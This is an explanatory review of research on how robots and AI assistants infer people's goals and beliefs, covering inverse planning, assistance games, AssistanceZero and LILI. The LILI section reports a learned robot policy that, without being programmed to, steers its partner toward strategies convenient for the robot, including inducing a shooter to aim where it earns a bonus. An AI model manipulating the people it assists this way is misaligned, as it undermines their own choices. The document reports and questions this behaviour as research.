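The kitchen robot still needs a way to work out its figure of 0.8. In the food-truck model, beliefs change only through what the student can see. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that Bayesian theory of mind generally takes beliefs as given, when it should derive them from what a person has seen and heard, in what order and from whom. Their example is a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can see only the label, will expect chocolate, unless a trusted friend has already told her to ignore the label because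 the bag holds popcorn. Gurney and Marsella propose representing such histories as a graph of people, facts and sources, and passing the resulting beliefs to a system that infers goals. They have specified the proposal formally and written a program that runs it, which shows that it is coherent but not that it predicts people's beliefs well. In the kitchen, a text message about the new shelves could reduce the correct figure from 0.8 to nearly zero, and a robot that tracks only lines of sight would miss the change.

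### Wrong ideas about how things work

People can also be mistaken about what their actions will do. Someone who wants a mug might keep pulling at a cupboard door that slides. An observer who assumes the person knows how the door works will struggle to explain the pulling, and may conclude that the person doesn't want a mug.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such mistakes from behaviour. They keep the Boltzmann formula but calculate the value of each action using the person's own idea of the transition probabilities, $\hat T$:

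$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

$V$ and $\gamma$ are defined as before. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the transition probabilities the person believes in, $\hat T$, are the real ones, and searches for the reward $R$. Reddy and colleagues first observe the person on practice tasks with known rewards and search for the $\hat T$ that makes the person's actions most likely. They can then use that $\hat T$ to interpret the same person's actions on new tasks.

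The algorithm needs to observe the person on several practice tasks with different targets. If there were only one target, it could fit any behaviour by inferring that the person expected every action to take them straight there.

In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of demonstrators who misunderstood their controls. It learned accurate rewards once Reddy and colleagues gave it the inferred $\hat T$. Estimating the rewards and $\hat T$ together worked better than random guessing but much worse than learning $\hat T$ first.

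They also tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant then worked out where the player expected each command to send the lander, and substituted the command that would come closest to doing that in the real game. This did not require inferring the player's reward function.

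With this help, players completed significantly more landings and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, but this change was not statistically significant. The lander moved 30% more slowly on average with the assistant, so some of the benefit may have come from players having more time to react.

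The method describes a person's misunderstanding with very few numbers, at most seven in the tasks with continuous movement. It also assumes that the misunderstanding doesn't change, although most people would eventually learn to slide the door. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. It considers people whose choices gradually approach a Boltzmann policy, and people with "no regret", meaning that their average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. It proves that some algorithms can reliably learn such people's preferences and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

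Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a person's reward and internal model together, without practice tasks. They note that a truly high reward and a falsely optimistic idea of what will happen can explain the same action. To limit this ambiguity, they use a prior that favours internal models that fit the recorded outcomes, and the strength of this preference is adjustable. When they assumed that the demonstrator understood the world very well, their algorithms did better on simulated robot-control tasks than the best existing methods that learn only from recordings. That assumption is sensible for copying an expert, but much less suitable for a robot helping someone who is confused, because it largely rules out the confusion in advance.

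Even well-informed people act against their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, extends inverse planning to model two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward rises so steeply as it gets close that people heading for something better change their minds and take it.

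Suppose a biscuit is worth 6 to someone and a fruit salad 10, and that a delay of $t$ minutes divides a reward's value by $1 + t$. When the biscuits are three minutes away and the salad four, their values are 1.5 and 2, so the person sets off for the salad. Their route takes them past the biscuit tin. When they reach it, the biscuit is worth 6 and the salad, still a minute away, is worth 5, so they eat a biscuit.

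An observer who assumes consistent planning will infer that this person likes biscuits better. Evans and colleagues' model can also allow for the possibility that the person preferred the salad but gave in to temptation, or that they didn't know the tin was there. When the researchers asked people to interpret the same choices, the participants also explained them by systematic errors and appeared to take those errors into account when judging preferences. A designer who wants a robot to do this has to decide in advance which errors its model should include.

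### Language models that write the hypotheses

Most of this work requires researchers to write down the possible goals, beliefs and rules by hand. Several systems from 2025 give much of that job to a language model and still use Bayesian inference to weigh the hypotheses. (A related system, ROTE, has a language model write short programs that describe behaviour, without beliefs or goals.)

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate the choice of which mental states to consider. Given a story and a question, their system starts with the smallest model that could answer it. A language model suggests possible values for each hidden variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely an action is given a goal and a belief. Ordinary arithmetic then combines these. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds a variable, such as a belief, or looks further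 back in the story. It scores each model $M$ by

$$U = -H - \alpha |M|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is the price of each one. A belief therefore has to reduce uncertainty by enough to justify the extra computation.

In one test story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk while the barista is busy. AutoToM's first model assigns equal probability to the barista believing the jug holds oat milk and believing it holds almond milk. After expanding the model, AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.9 to oat milk, the correct answer.

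Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM answered 82.4% correctly. GPT-4o, the language model it used, scored 63.4% alone, and the best reasoning model Zhang and colleagues tested scored 74.2%. The reasoning model o3-mini did slightly better than AutoToM on a set of questions about beliefs about beliefs, which take more computation to infer with every layer. All these language models are now far behind the best available, so the results are evidence only of what inverse planning added to models of that time.

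On the food-truck task, AutoToM's confidence correlated with human judgements at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, close to the original hand-built model's 0.91 and 0.78. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.30 and 0.04. In a simpler task where the agent could see everything, o3-mini matched human judgements slightly better than AutoToM, with a correlation of 0.97 against 0.93. Zhang and colleagues supplied captions describing each frame, so AutoToM did not have to interpret the pictures.

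Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, tried giving AutoToM captions written by language models, but found that the captions were too often wrong. Their own system, LIRAS, uses a model that handles both text and images. This model reads the instructions, writes a formal description of the world and the agent, and then reads the picture one square at a time. A separate program, which extends the goal-inference algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, does the inference.

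On the food-truck task, LIRAS's answers correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for the reasoning model o3. Ying and colleagues also had the language model write the same formal description and then answer the questions itself, without the inference program. The correlations dropped to 0.03 and 0.19, so in this test the language model could not solve the problem even though it could describe it well enough for the inference program to use.

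Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, reached a similar conclusion with a system called LAIP. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule. In one scenario, someone walks far enough to see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at a Chinese one, although a Mexican one is also open. GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes. LAIP gave 48.4% probability to the one that fits best, that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. GPT-4o gave it only 1.2% when answering directly. Calculating Bayes' rule exactly, instead of having the language model do it, helped some of the smaller models but made no difference to GPT-4o.

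Gelpí and colleagues also used *MMToM-QA* (2024), a benchmark that requires systems to infer goals and beliefs together. In one type of question, a person searching a flat passes a container without checking it and never goes back, which suggests they don't expect to find what they want inside. LAIP got 67.5% of the goal questions right, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. But a robot most needs a model of belief when the person holds a false belief, and in those cases LAIP got only 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for people and 68.0% for an earlier inverse-planning system.

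Designers still have to specify a lot. AutoToM chooses from a fixed set of mental variables, and a separate process must turn video into text. LIRAS works only on grids, and its instructions must list the available actions and spell out rules that people would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. In the restaurant experiments, Gelpí and colleagues gave LAIP a description of every room, every legal route and what is visible from each location. LAIP also needs a separate call to the language model for each hypothesis at each step. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotypes as hypotheses.

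Only Zhang and colleagues tested whether any of these methods helps a partner. They used AutoToM to infer the partner's goals for a simulated household helper, which ran on Puig and colleagues' planner and assisted with tasks such as setting a table and washing dishes. Over 20 episodes, the helper let a simulated partner finish 27.7% faster. The gain was 6.8% when GPT-4o inferred the goals and 6.3% when the goals were chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues left out the reasoning models because they took more than a minute per step. They also did not compare AutoToM with the hand-built goal inference that Puig and colleagues had designed for the same planner, so the experiment does not show whether automating the inference makes the helper less effective.

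## Helping while unsure of the goal

An assistant usually has to act before it can be certain what its partner wants. A single best guess is of limited use, because the right action also depends on how likely that guess is to be wrong.

In the two-cupboard kitchen, suppose that bringing the right item saves the person 4 seconds and bringing the wrong one delays them by 6. If the robot gives its guess a probability of $p$, fetching saves an expected $4p - 6(1-p)$, or $10p - 6$, seconds. After one step left at $\beta = 1$, $p$ is 0.88 and the expected saving is 2.8 seconds. At $\beta = 0.25$, $p$ is 0.62 and the expected saving is 0.2 seconds. Bringing a spoon would then be better if it saves a second whether the person wants coffee or cereal. The robot could also ask, which saves the full 4 seconds minus the time lost to the interruption. Asking is the best option if that loss is under 3 seconds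 when $p$ is 0.62, or under 1.2 seconds when $p$ is 0.88.

The robot can also wait for more evidence, but then there is less left to help with. *MindZero* (2026) studies this trade-off in a task where a helper must work out which two coloured blocks a person wants to put together. If the helper infers the goal too early, it may work towards the wrong one and then have to change course.

An assistant also has reason to keep its options open until it knows more. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an assistant that will learn the true reward function after a delay. Until then, the best behaviour balances expected reward against the ability to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be correct. In the kitchen, the assistant therefore has a reason not to start washing all the bowls while the person is still walking to a cupboard.

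### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem a general definition, which most researchers now call an assistance game. It has a set of states, separate sets of actions for the human and the robot, transition probabilities $T$, and a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. Chance picks a starting state and a parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. They try to find policies that maximise

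$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The reward is always the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee.

The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues is a special case, in which $\theta$ is a goal and the person follows a fixed policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. Fixing the policy turns the game into a POMDP for the robot, because the person becomes one more source of chance in the environment:

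$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

The full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the robot can see only $s$. Each human action is evidence about $\theta$, so the robot can update its belief by ordinary Bayesian goal inference. The robot's uncertainty now also affects which action it should choose. A robot that follows an optimal policy for the POMDP will ask, wait or hedge whenever doing so raises the expected reward, and the designer doesn't have to write a rule for each case.

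Finding that solution is very hard in the worst case, but the proof by Fern and colleagues relies on people whose actions reveal practically nothing about their goal until it is too late to help. They also studied an easier version, in which the assistant offers one helpful action at a time, and the person accepts it for a bonus of 1 if it suits their goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, a short-sighted one that always offers the action most likely to be useful has an expected shortfall of at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With eight equally likely recipes, it misses at most about three bonuses on average. Roughly, when a predictable person ignores the likeliest action and does something else, the goals that fit what they did had at most half the total probability, so each miss rules out goals that held at least half of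 it. The bound assumes that wrong offers carry no penalty, which isn't true in the kitchen.

A designer still has to say which goals are possible and how likely they are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the game requires the designer to specify a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function. A prior leaves more room for error because it only has to give the true goal some probability, but if that probability is zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

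### Paperclips and staples

Treating the person's policy as fixed leaves out the possibility that people may behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that the person has an incentive to act informatively, because the robot then becomes more helpful. Researchers call this behaviour pedagogic, and call a robot pragmatic if it interprets actions as deliberately informative.

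Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person who values paperclips at $\theta$ and staples at $1 - \theta$ makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. So if the person makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

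The same sums show when the sacrifice is worthwhile. Making one of each yields a total of 51, while making two staples yields $92(1-\theta)$, so the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts like this expert, so it misinterprets people who are trying to teach it.

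Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, using 500 random reward functions in each condition. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good areas. A robot running maximum-entropy IRL performed significantly better after watching the teacher. It learned best when it expected moderately noisy behaviour. A robot that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many rewards, so the teacher cannot show it which of them is correct.

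Working out the best pair of policies takes far more computation than responding to a person whose policy is fixed. One approach is to imagine a coordinator who gives the person a rule specifying an action for every possible $\theta$. With five actions and ten goals, there are nearly ten million such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human already knows everything relevant to reduce the computation exponentially without losing optimality. Their method also drops the requirement that the person be rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the computed policies had the human teach and the robot interpret the human's actions as teaching.

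A human can't be programmed to follow a convention, so the human and the assistant may have to find one through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats many times with changing preferences. They give the first efficient algorithms that guarantee the pair's average reward approaches, over many rounds, at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, repeatedly calculating a joint plan and seldom changing it. The assistant learns from the rewards it receives and does not have to infer $\theta$.

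There is some evidence that people act to inform others. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays so that another player could work out which door each key opened. A model that weighed informativeness against convenience correlated with their placements at 0.954, compared with 0.316 for a model that considered only convenience. Another 50 people then guessed which doors the keys opened, and treating the placements as deliberate clues improved the model's match to their guesses only from 0.906 to 0.949. However, the goal of the game was to inform the other player, and people may give this less thought when they are busy with a task such as making breakfast.

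### Correcting a robot with one block

Suppose a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the wide shape. The person actually wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side.

A robot that interprets the move literally, as if the person were building alone, assumes that someone who wants the wide shape always makes this move, and that someone who wants the tall shape makes it half the time, since they could add the two blocks in either order. The probability that the person wants the wide shape rises to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5)$, or 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Starting with a block on top would not have helped the person either.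 *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that whenever the starting probability is below one third, nothing the person can do will get them the wide shape. Assuming a more rational person does not remove this limit.

Someone who wanted the tall shape could have put the block on top and left no doubt, so a pragmatic robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute this inference in four stages, modelling a person who acts alone, a robot that responds to that person, a person who anticipates this response, and finally a robot that interprets the anticipating person's move. As the assumed person becomes perfectly reliable, the probability that the final robot assigns to the wide shape approaches 1, whatever it was at the start. The robot then adds its block at the side, so the person can correct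 a badly mistaken robot with a single move.

One round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, using computation proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. This requires that every goal have an action that signals only that goal, and that signalling not reduce the person's reward. The paperclip example fails the second condition because the person has to give up 0.02 in reward to signal the goal. The evidence is proofs and calculations on the block example, with no human participants. If a person makes an absent-minded move and the robot treats it as a signal, the robot will be confident about the wrong goal.

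### Asking for the red key

People can also just say what they want, though they tend to leave out whatever seems obvious. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that uses instructions and actions together. It assumes that the person has a joint plan $\pi$ in mind for both of them, follows their own part of it, and sometimes mentions a few of its important steps. For a goal $g$, actions $a^H_t$ and utterances $u_t$,

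$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \;\propto\; P(g, \pi)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi).$$

A planner supplies the probabilities of the actions, and a language model estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to say what the human partner said. The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain possible.

The formula deliberately leaves out the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS treated them as evidence about the joint plan, an assistant that had not moved yet might conclude that the person had chosen a goal that needed no help.

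Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a maze with locked doors, keys and four gems. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS infers from where they are heading which one they need. In another, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS picks the door that leads to both gems the person is likely to want, so it helps without knowing which one.

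On average, CLIPS gave the correct gem a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only the words and 0.31 for one that used only the actions. Human observers averaged 0.67. When the assistants then helped a simulated person, the words-only version's plans were 26% longer than CLIPS's and the actions-only version's were 68% longer. Combining words and actions also gave the best results on 25 household problems. However, the researchers wrote many of the problems to be ambiguous without context, and the simulated person followed a joint plan much as CLIPS assumes.

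CLIPS considers every goal on a fixed list, which becomes impractical as the list grows. It also cannot ask questions. It chooses each action as though the true goal will be revealed immediately afterwards, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, address both limits with a system called BALI. A language model proposes goals as the person cooks and talks, then scores how well each fits. With $n$ plausible goals, BALI asks a question when

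$$H(g) > C(t)\,\log n,$$

where $H(g)$ is the entropy of its belief about the goal and $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting. That cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. If there are two goals and "mug" has a probability of 0.73, BALI asks when $C$ is below 0.84. At a probability of 0.98, $C$ has to be below 0.14. It chooses the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most.

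In simulated cooking and a small demonstration with a real robot, BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods Ghose and colleagues compared it with, including one that used only language and one that used only actions. But its rule for when to ask depends only on how uncertain the robot is, not on whether the answer would change what the robot does next. The robot holding two plates for a table of two is unsure which table the person means, but it doesn't need to ask before handing over the plates.

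### Helping to build a house

Most tests of assistance games have involved ten or so possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a test with more than $10^{400}$. A person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are ten block types, including air. The assistant has over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. The reward is 1 for a correct change and −1 for an incorrect one. Some help, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

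Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants to help a fixed simulated person build a house, using PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. The basic version built 0% of the house. Removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for placing the right kind of block raised this to 7% at most. They think the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn to predict the house and act on the prediction at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none.

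AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go, and uses a neural network with four outputs. Two come from AlphaZero and estimate which actions are promising and how much future reward to expect. The other two predict the person's next action and the type of block that belongs at each location. Because the network keeps a separate set of probabilities for each location, it can estimate the reward for placing a block there without listing whole houses.

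To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs a tree search. It imagines an action of its own, samples a human response from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the imagined step. It repeats this many times, exploring the more promising actions further. During training, the network learns to imitate the choices that the search arrives at. It also learns to predict the real blueprint, which is available because the training takes place in simulation.

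On houses it had not seen in training, AssistanceZero built 27% of the goal. The simulated person's place-and-break actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone.

### Standing in for a person

Those figures all come from one simulated person, and an assistant that suits a poor imitation of people may not suit real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models. Two were trained only to build as well as possible, one with AlphaZero and the other with a version of PPO that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three were trained to imitate people, using recordings of five people over 18 building sessions, half of them with a human assistant. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward but starts from the imitation model's predictions of what a person would do. The table shows the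 first two models and the imitation and piKL models that used all 18 sessions. A lower prediction error means that the model gave higher probability to the actions real people took.

| Human model | Prediction error (people building alone) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

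The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation models predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL models were nearly as accurate and built at roughly human speed. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models, the piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the two reward-based models the worst. Knowing that people want to finish the house therefore helped mainly when combined with data on how they build.

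With the piKL model as its partner, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Two assistants based on imitation built less than 3%. One had learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts what a programmer will type. The other was trained further on recordings of an expert human assistant, but only nine sessions were available, so the comparison is weak evidence of what imitation could achieve with plenty of data.

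Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order of these conditions varied between participants to offset the effect of practice, and nobody knew which assistant they had. People needed significantly fewer place-and-break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave it 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it would remove the rest of the extra row.

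These results are good evidence that an assistant can help real people without knowing their goal or listing every possibility. They are weaker evidence that explicit prediction explains AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO, because the two differ in several other ways, including AssistanceZero's tree search and reuse of earlier experience. When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained their best PPO assistant to predict the house, its contribution fell from 7.2% to 2.8%, so prediction may not help if the assistant doesn't use it to plan. Memory was clearly important, since AssistanceZero's net contribution was about zero without it.

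Switching off the search after training made no measurable difference either, and the assistant still built 27% of the house. Without the search, it acts directly on the network's policy, without using the network's predictions of the blueprint or of the person's next move. Those predictions may therefore have been useful mainly in training, where they made the search possible and the search produced good actions for the policy to imitate. A deeper search might still have improved on that policy, because the tests allowed only 20 simulated continuations per action, about as many as the researchers' graphics card could handle in real time.

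## Replacing the full human model with a compressed summary

Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant acted well without consulting its predictions about the person, so a robot may be able to manage with much less than a full model of its partner's mind. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford University, argued for a simpler model in *The key to smarter robot collaborators* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020). "If we're trying to move a table together, we don't do belief modeling," she said. In her view, two people carrying a table respond to simple signals, such as each other's pushes and pulls, and "keep track of something that's much lower dimensional".

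The argument for a compressed summary rests on three claims: modelling a partner in full, including what the partner expects the robot to do, takes too much computation; people coordinate without doing it; and most tasks depend on only a few facts about the partner. If these claims are right, a robot should learn a short summary of those facts and ignore the rest. Each claim holds for only some tasks.

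### Plotting every move

Stanford Engineering's *To cooperate better, robots need to think about hidden agendas*, the university's own account of this research, likens theory of mind to programming a chess robot by plotting every potential move and its consequences. Inverse planning instead compares possible explanations for the action the person actually took. In the kitchen where somebody has swapped the mugs and bowls, it checks four combinations, however many other things the person could have done. It is slow when there are many explanations to compare, although shortcuts such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' partial plans reduce the computation.

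When a robot and a person adapt to each other, the robot's best move depends on how the person will respond, which depends on what the person expects from the robot, and so on. Each layer adds more work. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* that explicitly reasoning about another agent's intentions or policy can quickly become intractable, and that a learned summary avoids this recursion.

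Most inverse-planning systems, though, stop after one layer. Xie and colleagues cite the 2011 version of Baker and colleagues' model as an example of recursive reasoning, but the student in that model, who is looking for a food truck, isn't thinking about the observer. The computational argument is strong against exact, many-layered models but much weaker against a one-layer model with a short list of goals, which is what an engineer would realistically consider.

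### What people keep track of

In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers reason that people have limited knowledge and computing power, and so "likely" keep track of simpler things than each other's full policies. This claim has less evidence behind it than its prominence suggests. The paper supports it by citing a general book on bounded rationality, not experiments on people working together.

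More recent psychology gives the idea some support. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that people often perceive others as following a script. For example, a driver who sees somebody step onto a pedestrian crossing can stop without working out where that person is going or what they believe. But participants in the food-truck experiments clearly did consider what the student knew. They had time to think and no other task, which is rarely true of drivers. People can probably use either approach, depending on the situation.

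Carrying a table is also an easy case because the two carriers usually have the same goal and are in constant physical contact. If one of them is walking backwards towards a step, the other will call out a warning because they realise that their partner can't see it. A pair that tracked only forces would not know a warning was needed, so the one walking backwards could fall.

According to Stanford Engineering, people going about their day concentrate on what the other person "is trying to accomplish". Inverse planning also infers goals, so on this description the two approaches are closer than the chess comparison implies. They differ mainly in how the robot gets its answer and in the form of that answer.

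### Eight numbers

Xie and colleagues developed a method called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), which suits a robot that meets the same partner many times. They assume that the partner keeps to one strategy throughout each interaction but may change it before the next. The robot never observes this strategy. After interaction $i$, it has only its own record, $\tau^i$, of the states it was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received.

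A small neural network, the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, turns that record into eight numbers, $z^{i+1}$, which represent the strategy the partner will use next time. Nobody can label the correct numbers, so the training signal comes from a second network, the decoder. Given $z$ and the robot's current state and action, the decoder predicts the next state and the reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

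$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p\big(s^i_{t+1}, r^i_t \mid s^i_t, a^i_t, z^i\big), \qquad z^i = \mathcal{E}(\tau^{i-1}).$$

The encoder therefore needs to preserve only the facts about the partner that affect what happens to the robot.

The robot also learns a policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, that chooses its actions in light of the eight numbers. Reinforcement learning trains this policy to maximise reward over the whole series of interactions:

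$$\max_\pi \sum_{i} \gamma^i\, E\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, z^i)\right].$$

Since later interactions count too, the robot can benefit from acting now in ways that lead its partner towards a convenient strategy. Nobody has to program this influence, which raises ethical questions when the partner is a person. A simpler variant treats each interaction separately and leaves out this influence.

In one simulation, a robot chased a hidden target that moved around a circle, clockwise if the robot's last attempt ended inside the circle and anticlockwise if it ended outside. The variant without influence learned to reach the target wherever it went. Full LILI learned to stop slightly short of the target or slightly past it, so that the target moved back and forth near the robot's starting point, where it was easiest to reach.

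In the main experiment, one robot arm learned to defend against another at air hockey. The shooting robot chose among left, middle and right, and always aimed away from where the defender had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with no summary of the opponent, learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44%. Random movement blocked 18%. When the defender got a bonus for blocking on the left, LILI induced the shooter to aim there 41% of the time. Against the variant without influence, the shooter's shots stayed evenly spread.

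These results show that a summary of the partner is much better than none, but not that it is better than theory of mind, because none of the competing methods inferred goals or beliefs as inverse planning does. A programmer could have written a complete model of this opponent by hand, with three possible targets and one rule for switching between them. LILI mainly reduced the design effort, since nobody had to specify the targets or how the shooter chose among them.

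In the simulations, LILI performed nearly as well as an "oracle" that knew the other agent's hidden intention from the start, so a more accurate estimate of the partner's current intention could have improved the results in those tasks only slightly.

Xie and colleagues then brought in one expert human player, who practised for ten minutes and followed the same rule as the robot shooter. The variant without influence blocked 29 of 40 shots and soft actor-critic blocked 18 of 40, a gap that is probably too large to be luck. But while the player's aim was imperfect, the strategy was still the robot's, so the experiment tests whether the method tolerates noise more than whether it can summarise a person.

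Full LILI didn't get a proper test against the human because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when shots were slightly off. Stanford Engineering describes the results with a human as "similar but not quite as impressive", which is more favorable than the paper's account. Pandemic restrictions on laboratory access prevented a planned larger study with at least ten people.

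### When a few numbers are enough

A summary is sufficient for a task if the rest of the history would not change the robot's predictions. Write $h$ for everything the robot has observed and $z$ for the summary. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the condition is

$$P(s', r \mid s, a, h) = P(s', r \mid s, a, z),$$

and the robot must also be able to update $z$ after each new observation without going back to $h$.

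When this holds, a robot can do as well with the summary as with the full record, even if it would have used the full record to infer beliefs and rewards, because inference can't extract information that the record doesn't contain. Theory of mind adds assumptions, such as that people walk towards the place where they think something is. These assumptions are useful when the robot has too little data to learn the pattern, or when the situation changes.

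If the kitchen robot's only job is to open the cupboard that the person is walking towards, it needs to know just whether they are heading left or right. If they are heading left, it should open the left door even if the bowl they are looking for is somewhere else. A summary can therefore leave out what the person wants and believes without making the robot worse at this job.

Fetching the item is harder. Suppose the robot trained in a kitchen where the mugs were always in the left cupboard. It could have learned to bring a mug when the person steps left, or to bring whatever is in the left cupboard. Both policies would have earned the same reward, so the training data doesn't favour either. If someone then swaps the mugs and bowls while the person is out, as in the earlier example, bringing a mug is right 73% of the time and bringing the contents of the left cupboard only 27%. A robot that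 models the person's beliefs can work out the 73% without ever having seen a swap.

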